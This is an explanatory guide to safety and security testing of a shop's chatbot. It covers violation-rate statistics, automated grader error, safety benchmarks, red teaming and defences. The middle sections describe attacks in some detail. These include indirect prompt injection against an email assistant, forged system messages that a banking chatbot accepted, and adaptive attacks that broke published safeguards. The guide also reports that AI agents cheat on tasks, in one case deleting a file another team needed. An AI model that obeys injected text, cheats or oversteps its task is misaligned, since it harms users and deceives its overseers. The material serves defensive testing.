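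If no trial produces a violation, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the violation rate. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a violation. If one answer breaks the policy, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, but the shop's 1,000 questions are five versions each of 200 originals. If the chatbot fails on one version, it will probably fail on some of the others. In the worst case, it always passes or fails all five together, and the 1,000 answers contain no more information than 200 would. Testing more versions of the stain question also wouldn't show how the chatbot answers questions about drain unblockers.

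A team also has to decide how many times to ask each question, since a single try can easily miss a rare fault. If a question produces a dangerous answer 2% of the time and the team asks it 50 times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 150 tries. Repetition is worthwhile for questions where a single bad answer could injure somebody, but otherwise the team will usually learn more from new questions. The same calculation applies to an attacker, who can keep asking until the chatbot gives a dangerous answer. Google suggests limiting how many queries one user can send in a given period, which slows such attacks.

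### Labelling the answers

The next step is to decide which of the 1,000 answers break the policy. Meier-Hellstern wrote that Google at first relied entirely on human raters, who were slow and inconsistent because they had no standard definitions. Google then gave raters guidelines that followed its policies. It used automated graders (classifiers or language models that label outputs in place of a person) for most of the work and had experts judge complex or ambiguous cases.

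Google warns developers that automated graders may be inaccurate on loosely defined ideas such as hate speech, and tells them to have people check labels assigned with low confidence. It also suggests that people rate a sample of the answers. This can catch wrong labels assigned with high confidence, which a review of only the uncertain cases would miss. The work can be unpleasant because raters, like content moderators, have to read disturbing material.

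Human raters also disagree, partly because of their backgrounds and beliefs. If the chatbot jokes about a customer's accent, two raters might think the joke is harmless while a third, who has that accent, finds it demeaning. A majority vote would record no violation. Google's researchers found systematic differences between groups of raters, and between raters and the experts whose labels usually count as correct. They published a dataset, DICES, that preserves the disagreements.

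The shop would do well to record the disagreement over the accent joke and ask who the joke would hurt. For a disagreement over a cleaning product, it could instead ask a chemist, because that is a question of fact.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An automated grader can miss violations, and it can flag acceptable answers by mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it catches. Its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of mistake with a formula from 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. They apply it to the share of correct answers, but it works in the same way for violations:

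true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the shop's grader flags 50 of the 1,000 answers, an observed rate of 5%, and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The estimate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. The raw figure was more than twice as high. The expected counts show why:

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
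|---|---|---|---|
| Answer breaks the policy | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Answer is acceptable | 29 | 948 | 977 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The grader wrongly flags only 3% of acceptable answers, but there are so many acceptable answers that false alarms outnumber the real violations it catches, and the raw figure is too high. With this grader, the raw figure would be too low if the true violation rate were above about 23%.

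The shop has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity by comparing the grader's labels with people's. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in these estimates in their confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the results reasonably well. If the shop had checked the grader on 100 violations and 100 acceptable answers, their method would give a 95% interval from zero to about 6%. If it had checked 1,000 acceptable answers instead of 100, the interval would be roughly 0.4% to 4.4%. Both intervals treat the 1,000 test answers as independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

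When violations are rare, human raters' time is best spent measuring how often the grader raises false alarms. The method treats human labels as correct, so it can't remove the raters' own errors or disagreements.

The formula gives a negative estimate when the observed rate is lower than the grader's false alarm rate, as it would be if this grader had flagged 2% of the answers. Lee and colleagues would report such an estimate as zero. No amount of automated testing with such a grader alone could usefully confirm a rate as low as 0.1%. The shop could instead have somebody read all 50 flagged answers. That would remove the false alarms and leave about 21 confirmed violations, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives about 23 again.

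### Why customers will meet a different rate

The 2.3% applies only to the shop's deliberately difficult questions. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a question like those in the test set, the shop could expect such questions to lead to about 2.3 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend a similar calculation, which multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in real conversations. In one of their examples, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Requests involving hate were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real chats. Despite the similar refusal rates, the estimates therefore came to about one unrefused request per 100,000 queries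 for self-harm and seven for hate.

These estimates are rough. A model can fail to refuse and still give a harmless answer, and the requests people make to a general chatbot may differ from those they make to a shop's chatbot. The true figure could be higher if customers ask things that no tester imagined, or if somebody posts a successful trick online and thousands of people copy it. Only monitoring after release can show how close the estimate was.

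### Setting a release threshold

The shop still has to decide what result is good enough. It needs a separate limit for each category, because an overall rate can hide a high rate in one of them. If all 23 violations were in dangerous product advice, for example, the rate in that category would be 23 out of 200, or 11.5%. The shop might accept 2% for mildly offensive replies and 0.1% for advice that could poison someone.

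The limit should also take account of the number of tests. A team that wants to be sure of staying under it should compare it with the top of the confidence interval. The shop's chatbot would then fail a 2% limit if its estimate were 1.5% but the interval ran up to 3%.

A chatbot can pass any threshold by luck if the team repeats the test enough times. Suppose a chatbot must give 300 clean answers out of 300 to pass, and its true violation rate is 0.5%. It has about a 22% chance of passing a single test. If the team runs the test up to five times without changing the chatbot, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 72%. The team should decide in advance how many attempts it will allow, and keep the failed results.

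### Refusing too much

A chatbot can meet its violation limit simply by refusing more often, so the shop needs a second set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill mould on a bathroom wall or which knife is best for boning a chicken. If the chatbot refuses 30 of 200 such questions, its refusal rate on harmless questions is 15%. The team can set a limit for this rate too and require the chatbot to meet both limits.

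Some refusals are dangerous. A customer who has mixed two products and feels dizzy needs to be told to get into fresh air and call for help. A chatbot that refuses to discuss toxic gas would not give that advice, yet it would pass a simple test for harmful content.

Refusal rates depend on the choice of questions as heavily as violation rates do. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites earlier work in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across benchmarks for excessive refusal. So the shop's 15% is useful mainly for comparison with its later results on the same questions.

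### Fixing the faults and testing again

Google's workflow ends with a report that gives rates and examples of serious failures. The team uses it to choose safeguards, such as extra training, filters or lists of blocked terms. Google also suggests replacing free typing with a drop-down list, showing a pre-written reply when a filter detects a problem, and generating several answers and ranking them for safety. The shop could have its chatbot show a fixed warning approved by a chemist whenever a customer asks about combining cleaning products.

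The team should then repeat the test with the original questions and some new ones. A filter that blocks the word "bleach" might correct every failure in the original set but miss questions that use a brand name. The team should also rerun the harmless questions, since the same filter would block people who only want to know how to whiten a shirt with bleach.

A new base model also calls for a full retest, whether the shop or its supplier made the change. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much models can differ. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra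 cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate Faisal reports from the tracker is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Cheating is a different problem from harmful content, but a product inherits both from its base model. A company that switched from one Gemini 4 model to the other could more than double its product's cheating rate or cut it by more than half, depending on the direction, without changing its own code. It also can't predict one kind of failure from another. Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate was ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's, but in Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse, attacks aimed at getting help with chemical weapons succeeded about four times as often against Neon as against Astra, and attacks involving biological weapons about twice as often.

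The grader needs checking again too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used exam questions in mathematics and biology to test what happens when researchers measure a grader's accuracy on one model's answers and reuse the figures for another's. He scored each grader by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting one, so that a perfect grader scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. In biology, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. In the subject where the problem was more severe, reusing the figures made the better model appear worse, with apparently high confidence. Exam answers differ from harmful content, but a new base model could easily phrase its bad answers in ways that are new to the shop's grader.

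### Languages other than English

A chatbot that passes safety tests in English may fail them in another language. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of widely used ones. The forum, an industry group, adds that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Its paper is about weapons and advanced cyberattacks, but missing safety training would also affect advice on household chemicals.

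If the shop sells in Poland, it could translate its 1,000 questions, which would make the Polish and English results easy to compare. But translated questions tend to miss slang, local brand names and insults that have no English equivalent, so a native speaker should write some of the Polish questions from scratch. The shop also needs Polish-speaking raters to check the automated grader, because its sensitivity may not be the same in Polish as in English.

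### What shared benchmarks add

The shop's own test set can show whether another base model would be safer only if the shop tests that model too. Shared benchmarks make such comparisons easier. The best-known attempt at an industry standard is AILuminate, from the non-profit association MLCommons. Its first full version covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and specialised advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*).

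Three suppliers wrote the questions, and MLCommons divided the questions at random into a practice set, which developers can use, and an official set, which it keeps secret. Each set contains 12,000 questions, 1,000 per hazard. The suppliers wrote them as malicious or vulnerable people might ask for something hazardous, either directly or with a simple excuse such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Several automated graders together judge the system's answers. To train the graders, MLCommons had three people label each sample answer and used the majority label. It also keeps the graders' details secret, because a developer could otherwise use the graders as a filter and get a perfect score from an imperfect system.

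AILuminate reports the percentage of a system's answers that break the rules and also gives the system a grade. A system earns "Excellent" if that percentage is 0.1% or lower. The other four grades compare it with a reference score, which comes from the two safest small models with openly available weights. If the reference score were 2%, a system would be "Very Good" at 1% or below, "Good" between 1% and 3%, "Fair" from 3% and "Poor" from 6%. The standard for these four grades will therefore rise as those small models improve.

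Most of this is beyond what a shop could do alone. It would help the shop choose a base model, but it would not replace the shop's own tests. AILuminate's questions come from people seeking hazardous material, not from ordinary customers, such as one with a stained carpet. For specialised advice, such as health or legal questions, the graders check for a disclaimer but not whether the advice is true. The benchmark uses single questions with no follow-up, and the researchers expect that an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model would succeed much more often. They wrote the standard in American English with US norms in mind. MLCommons has since added French, and Chinese and Hindi are in development.

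Grader error is the largest source of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues have observed. They designed the graders to miss as few violations as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms in return. They argue that the false alarms have little effect on the grades because the reference score contains the same bias. That is true only if the graders make similar mistakes on every model's answers, and Fiedler's results give some reason to doubt that they do.

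The argument also doesn't apply to the top grade, "Excellent", which has a fixed limit of 0.1%, or 12 violations in 12,000 answers. Graders that wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable answers would report 120 violations by a flawless system. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system has earned "Excellent", and grader error may be part of the reason. That newer benchmark adds attempts to trick models into breaking their rules, and MLCommons describes its graders' error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

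MLCommons has been unusually open about such problems. When it produced an earlier version of the benchmark in 2024, its researchers listed the ways the results could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 people then worked on fixing these problems for AILuminate. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) turned the list into a general catalogue, and its compilers added many more problems over the following months.

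### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Several research groups have recently checked whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest, with fairly discouraging results. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers already knew about. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass or failure rate. Just 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm, so most would count a rude joke and a recipe for poison as one failure each. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about AI benchmarks of all kinds, published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

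A single score can also mix several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether scores on four sets of questions from HELM Safety, a widely read comparison of models, reflected one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of the sets, models passed 92% to 94% of the questions on average, which makes it hard to tell good models apart.

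The fourth set, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%. It includes direct harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results from 81 models on 398 of its questions and tried to predict them from the rest. Their predictions were considerably better when they assumed that each model had three separate tendencies, one for each type of request, than when they assumed a single tendency to refuse.

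The overall score can mislead anyone using it to choose a model. A model that failed all 100 copyright questions and passed everything else would score about 75%, and so would a model that never reproduced copyrighted text but complied with a third of the dangerous requests. The shop would much prefer the first model, but it couldn't tell the two apart from their overall scores.

A safety benchmark may measure something other than safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. One of them, the accuracy score from a test for social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. A model might therefore improve its bias score by getting better at reasoning.

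Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined the questions and graders of five safety benchmarks separately, using every benchmark's grader to judge the answers to every benchmark's questions. All five benchmarks drew their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies. The researchers collected each answer only once, from 13 fairly small open models, so differences between graders could not come from chance variation in the answers.

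One benchmark's own grader labelled 97% of the answers to its questions unsafe, while the other four graders labelled between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. The benchmark's grader was an old, small model that counted almost any reply as a violation, and the researchers left it out when they ranked the models. Even without it, the highest figure was nearly four times the lowest, largely because the graders applied different standards. The strictest standard counted an answer as unsafe only if it contained specific harmful details, while another counted anything that raised an ethical concern.

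Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the grader generally affected the results more than changing the questions did, though they regard this as suggestive because they had only 13 models. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fairly concrete harms, such as fraud and adult content, but differently on privacy, hate and political campaigning, where much depends on context.

The safest and least safe models ranked roughly the same whichever combination of questions and grader the researchers used. The rankings of models in the middle changed more, especially for those trained further for a specialist field. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 places. Many companies build products on models like these, and a company choosing between two of them would learn more by testing both with its own questions and having the same people check the answers.

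## Testing for security weaknesses

A security tester picks something an attacker might want, such as a refund or a stranger's address, and tries to get it by any permitted method. Tests for harmful content start with a set of questions instead. Much of this security work is called red teaming, a term from US military exercises of the early 1960s in which the "red" side played the Soviet Union. Google uses the term for acting out a complete attack with a specific goal, while its adversarial testing can be narrower, such as searching for individual prompts that make a model misbehave (Fabian and Crisp, 2023, *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*).

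### Planning backwards from the damage

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends starting with the damage an attack could do and working backwards to how it could be caused, because this makes the findings more likely to concern real risks. The shop's team might worry most about the chatbot paying refunds to people who aren't owed them, revealing addresses, or sending customers a link to a fake payment page.

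The team then decides who might attack. Before each exercise, Google's AI Red Team defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, according to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026). The shop's attacker might be a fraudster with an ordinary customer account, or a rival who can only post product reviews and would have to make the chatbot misbehave during somebody else's conversation.

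The team also needs a map of what the chatbot can read and do. Grzelak, Olive and Pande, in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper from Google, recommend an inventory of the data, models, systems and controls, and how they depend on one another. The shop's might begin like this:

| Part of the product | Who can put text into it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The customer | The customer talks the chatbot into an undeserved refund |
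| Product reviews | Anyone with an account | A review makes the chatbot send other customers a dangerous link |
| Order records | Staff, and customers who fill in delivery notes | A delivery note makes the chatbot reveal or change an order |
| Refund tool | Nobody directly; the model decides when to use it | Any of the attacks above ends in a payment |

Testers look for ways that text written by outsiders could trigger actions that cost money or reveal data. For example, they can easily miss the delivery notes in a shop's order records, because customers write the notes but the records look like the shop's own data.

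The choice of model affects which attacks are worth trying. Microsoft notes that larger models can often interpret instructions in an unusual encoding but smaller ones may not, so testing a smaller model for this weakness would probably waste time. In one model family that Microsoft tested, the larger models were also better at following users' instructions, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to manipulate.

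Finally, the team needs rules for the exercise. Google's testers never touch real customer data, even when they find a fault that exposes it. They create fake accounts to attack, and keep a detailed log so that defenders can tell the exercise from a real attack and later check which of the testers' actions they missed. The shop could invent 20 customers with orders and addresses, log in as one of them, and try to get the details of the other 19.

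### Attacking the whole product

Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can take actions or read sensitive information. Grzelak and colleagues add that testing each component separately isn't enough, because some weaknesses arise from how the components interact.

*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes how testers from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, attacked a banking chatbot before release. They found an exposed connection that let them send their own commands to the database and take control of its server, an old type of flaw that has nothing to do with AI. They also found that the application sent the chat history back to the server in a form they could easily edit, so they added false messages that appeared to come from the system itself. The model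 accepted these as genuine, which let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts.

A tester who only typed questions into the chat window would probably have missed both flaws. The remedies are conventional too. The server can sign the history cryptographically, which reveals any later change, and discard "system" messages that arrive from the customer's side. Mandiant sells this kind of testing and chose the case, so the case shows what such a test can find but not how many chatbots have the same flaws.

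One of Microsoft's cases involved a conventional software flaw. An application that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video component. Without having to trick a model, an attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the service to send requests to internal systems outsiders couldn't reach. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

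Tests of ordinary code also give more reliable results than tests of a model. Grzelak and colleagues warn that even when a model passes several tests, an attacker may design an input that the testers never tried. They suggest surrounding the model with fixed rules that developers can test separately. The shop's refund tool, for instance, could reject any amount above the price the customer paid. A programmer could check that rule in minutes, and it would work the same way whatever amount the model entered.

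### How indirect prompt injection works

Suppose an email assistant can summarise a person's messages and send replies. An indirect prompt injection could proceed as follows:

1. An attacker sends the person an email that contains an instruction meant for the assistant, perhaps in text that the person can't see.
2. The person asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages.
3. The software combines this request with the text of the emails and passes everything to the model.
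4. The model can't reliably tell the user's instructions from text it should only summarise, and it follows the attacker's instruction.

The damage depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only write summaries, it might include a link to a malicious website. If it can also send and delete emails, it might use the user's authority to forward private messages or delete important ones, even though the user only asked for a summary. Researchers found a flaw of this general kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025.

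The same trick works in other settings. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) mentions researchers who put instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to recommend them. Attackers also have little to lose. Fabian and Crisp describe a fraudster who adds hidden text to an email, hoping an AI filter will classify the email as legitimate, and who is no worse off if the text doesn't affect the filter.

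Prompt injection usually harms a particular user, for example by stealing data or deleting files. It differs from a jailbreak, in which users themselves try to make a model break its maker's rules, usually to get harmful content.

To test the shop's chatbot, a tester could post a review containing an instruction to refund a dummy order. A colleague would then ask the chatbot an ordinary question about the product. They should check the record of the chatbot's actions as well as its reply, since it could answer correctly and still issue the refund. They would repeat the test for every source of text in the inventory.

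The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker achieves the goal. Researchers often calculate it with AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals in a simulated environment. Testers should also check that the product still performs its intended tasks. For example, a chatbot that never reads reviews can't be affected by instructions hidden in them, but it also can't tell a customer whether other buyers found a pair of boots waterproof.

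### Microsoft's account of testing 100 products

Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Its paper describes attacks in five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. For example, when a scammer hides an instruction in an email that an AI assistant reads, the system is the assistant, the actor is the scammer and the technique is the hidden instruction. The weakness is the model's difficulty in separating instructions from data, and the impact might be malware on the user's computer.

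The actor doesn't have to be hostile. Microsoft uses the same scheme for ordinary people who run into a failure by accident, as in two of these three cases:

| System | Actor | Technique | Weakness | Possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-processing application | Attacker | Upload a specially made video file | Outdated component | Access to internal systems |
| Chatbot | Distressed user | Hold a series of conversations about grief, mental health or self-harm | Inadequate safety training | Harm to the user's mental health |
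| Image generator | Average user | Ask for pictures of people without giving their gender | Bias in the model | Images that reinforce stereotypes |

To test the chatbot, the testers played the distressed user. A reply that sounds kind in one conversation could be dangerous in another, so a person has to judge it in context. Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give testers examples of acceptable and risky behaviour.

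For the image generator, the testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss, generated 50 images from each, and labelled the people's genders by hand. They needed many images because a single picture of a female secretary is no evidence of bias. If 45 of the 50 secretaries were women, the estimated rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. Microsoft published four sample images but no counts, so readers can't tell how biased the generator was.

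Microsoft found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Much academic research uses attacks calculated from a model's internal workings, which most commercial products don't expose. Real attackers usually write persuasive text instead. In one test, a model that normally refused to help with illegal activities often complied when the testers put such requests inside an image. In another, the testers combined several weaknesses. They found the names of internal functions, used an indirect injection to produce a program that called them, and ran the program to extract private user data.

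Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations on an attack and scores the answers. This lets testers try many more attacks and estimate how often each one works. Microsoft still relies on people to decide which risks matter and to judge answers in fields such as medicine, where it found automated graders less reliable. It also considers red teaming different from benchmarking, because a benchmark can measure only the kinds of harm its makers already had in mind.

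The paper is useful as a description of how an experienced team works, but Microsoft is reporting on its own work and selected the cases. The paper doesn't give the share of operations that found a serious fault, the share of faults that developers fixed, or any estimate of harm prevented. The red team identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. The video case shows that testing can lead to a fix, and Microsoft also describes repeated rounds of testing and fixing for its Phi-3 models. Microsoft doesn't report what happened after testing for most of the hundred products.

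### What Google reports

Google told the OECD that its AI Red Team simulates security attackers, while its Content Adversarial Red Team looks for weaknesses such as harmful outputs. Google says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the content team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents.

This is not a count of security tests. It also gives little information about results, because Google doesn't report how many faults the exercises found or how many it fixed. Even a count of faults would be hard to interpret, since a team may find none because the product is safe or because the testing was poor.

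Payments to outside researchers are slightly more informative. Google's *Advancing AI safely and responsibly* reports that the company paid over $17 million in 2025 to more than 700 people who contributed to the safety and security of its products. Google presumably paid for real weaknesses, including some its own testers must have missed. But the report doesn't specify how much of the money was for generative AI.

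In a report from the early days of Google's AI Red Team, Fabian and Crisp call the investment in the team "highly successful" but give no figures. They say the team learned that some attacks on AI have no simple fix, but that ordinary precautions, such as restricting access to models, greatly reduce the risk from many others. They also recommend trying new techniques on products that have already passed testing, because these may reveal faults that earlier tests missed.

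### Why passing a fixed test is weak evidence

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini models against indirect prompt injection. Google says that constant automated attacks on Gemini have helped to significantly improve the model's protection against such injections, but it gives no figure on its safety page. To interpret such a figure, readers would also need to know whether the attacks came from a fixed list or adapted to the model's defences.

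A fixed test uses a list of known attacks. A filter that recognises every attack on a public list may still miss attacks that are worded differently. An adaptive attacker changes each attempt based on the result of the last. Software can do this too, by generating a batch of attacks, scoring how close each one came to working, and using the best to write the next batch.

Fixed and adaptive tests can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these safeguards had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

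| Safeguard | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request, or marking which text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections | 0% | 28% | *AutoDojo* |

The PIGuard figures come from *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested ten safeguards with a fairly cheap automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 71% of their attacks on PIGuard, but they used a different base model and gave their attacker more help, including the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on the attacker's skill, budget and information, and a low success rate may only mean that the attacker was weak.

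People were better attackers than software. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in each scenario. Some attacks succeeded by presenting the malicious action as a routine step in the user's own task. A filter can't easily block such messages without also blocking legitimate ones.

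Nasr and colleagues tested whether each safeguard could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so their rates don't predict how often criminals will succeed against a real shop. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the safeguard. The original developers' near-zero rates are more misleading for anyone deciding whether a product is safe to release, because those developers had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or fairly weak automated ones.

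Safeguards outside the model have done better than those that rely on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. It tested nine defense configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, and every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all.

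The only safeguard that worked was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This is a strong result, but the problem was narrow because the developers knew exactly what the code had to block. The shop could write a similar check to stop any reply containing an address from another customer's record, but a check that recognises bad advice would be much harder to write.

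Code can also control what a model is allowed to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Progent, a tool that enforces permissions outside the model. Progent's developers tested it with adaptive attacks and a simulated user who approved changes automatically, and reported that roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the attacks succeeded. The results of Nasr and colleagues are a reason to treat developers' own figures with some caution, especially here, because the language model that writes Progent's permission rules may itself be open to manipulation. But *AutoDojo* also found that some safeguards of this general type gave real protection against its adaptive attacks.

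### Designing for attacks that succeed

Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't something a company can "solve" and move on from. Microsoft advises developers to assume that a model that has read untrusted text could produce any output and reveal any private information in that text. On that assumption, the developer's job is to limit what a hijacked model can do.

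The first safeguard is to limit permissions. Grzelak and colleagues recommend giving a model only the access it needs for the task. The shop's order system could release only the logged-in customer's records to the chatbot. An instruction hidden in a review then couldn't make the chatbot reveal another customer's address, because the chatbot would never receive that address. The shop could also allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order.

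A tester can check these limits with an ordinary software test, without having to manipulate the model. The tester sends forbidden commands directly to the order system, as a hijacked chatbot might, and the test passes only if the system rejects them.

A person can confirm each action that is risky or hard to reverse. The AI agent in Google's Chrome browser needs the user's approval before it makes a payment, posts on social media or uses login details. Google also restricts the agent to data related to the task and has added a second model that can block actions that don't match the user's request.

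The person who confirms an action should not be someone who might be the attacker. An email assistant can ask its user to confirm, because the user would be the victim of an injection. The shop's customer may be the attacker, so a member of staff should approve refunds instead. Staff who have to approve hundreds of small refunds a day may stop reading the requests, so the shop could let the chatbot pay refunds below £20 and send larger ones to staff, accepting that it will occasionally pay a small fraudulent refund.

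Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to add and stop some simple attacks, but the shop shouldn't make a filter the only barrier between a product review and its refund tool. Fixed tests are also useful for confirming that old attacks still fail after each update.

A small team can do some adaptive testing too. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend time trying to break their own safeguards, and want human testers to know how the safeguards work. The team could show a tester its filter and instructions, and give the tester several days to revise each failed attack. That would be a harder test than running 1,000 old attacks once.

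### Whether red teaming is "security theater"

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) applied the term to AI in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, after examining six exercises and 104 research papers. They accept that red teaming is valuable and that companies may use it effectively in private. But they say it verges on security theatre to present red teaming as an answer to every risk, particularly to reassure regulators, when nobody agrees on what it involves.

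The six exercises covered models and products from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. All found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model. A company can fix a fault and then release the product, so this isn't damning in itself. But the companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders found it hard to tell whether they had dealt with the risks. The companies published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the cases.

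The choice of testers also affected what they found. Members of the public and paid online workers usually had less than an hour per task, and some kept returning to subjects that easily produced harmful answers. More difficult risks may have gone untested. Experts had more time, and two of their exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Feffer and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest. A company's own team may be reluctant to recommend stopping a launch, and outsiders who would recommend it usually can't enforce it.

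Yet in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is the study's best argument for red teaming, and it supports combining red teaming with other tests. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* likewise describes red teaming as a small part of the tools developers need, and criticises current practice for concentrating on technical flaws in models.

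In its paper on red teaming 100 products, Microsoft acknowledges the general scepticism about the practice. It answers that no system is completely secure, so the aim should be to raise the cost of a successful attack, ideally well above what the attacker stands to gain. It hopes that prompt injection will become much less of a problem, as buffer overflows have. Attackers widely exploited these memory errors in the early 2000s, and better engineering has since made such attacks much less of a problem without eliminating them.

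This is a reasonable aim, and it means one more successful attack doesn't prove the testing was pointless. But it doesn't fully answer Feffer and colleagues, who object that outsiders can't tell what an exercise has achieved. To show that its testing has made attacks harder, a company would need to report how much time or how many attempts an attack took before and after the fixes. Microsoft gives no such figures for the products in its paper, and says that jailbreaking most models still took little effort at the time of writing.

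The effort needed for an attack is also an imperfect measure of safety. An attack may take a week to find, but anyone can copy it in a minute once it is online. And a man trying to find a former partner's address may be willing to put in far more effort than a thief would for the same information.

Feffer and colleagues list questions that would make exercises easier to judge. Before testing, a team should record which version it will attack, what kind of attacker it assumes, how much time the testers have and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, it should record who will fix each fault and how they will check that the fix works. Suppose a tester took ten minutes to get an undeserved refund from the shop's chatbot. After the fix, the same tester, knowing exactly what had changed, tried for two days and failed. The shop would then have some evidence that the fix had made that attack harder.

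## Testing for privacy leaks

A privacy test checks whether information about people reaches somebody who shouldn't have it. Prompt injection is one route to private data, but many leaks need no attacker. A generative AI product can leak in four main ways:

1. The model reproduces text from its training data, such as a private person's phone number from an old web page.
2. The product shows one user's data to another.
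3. The product reveals private documents or hidden instructions that it can read.
4. The product infers a personal fact, or passes one on to somebody who has no reason to know it.

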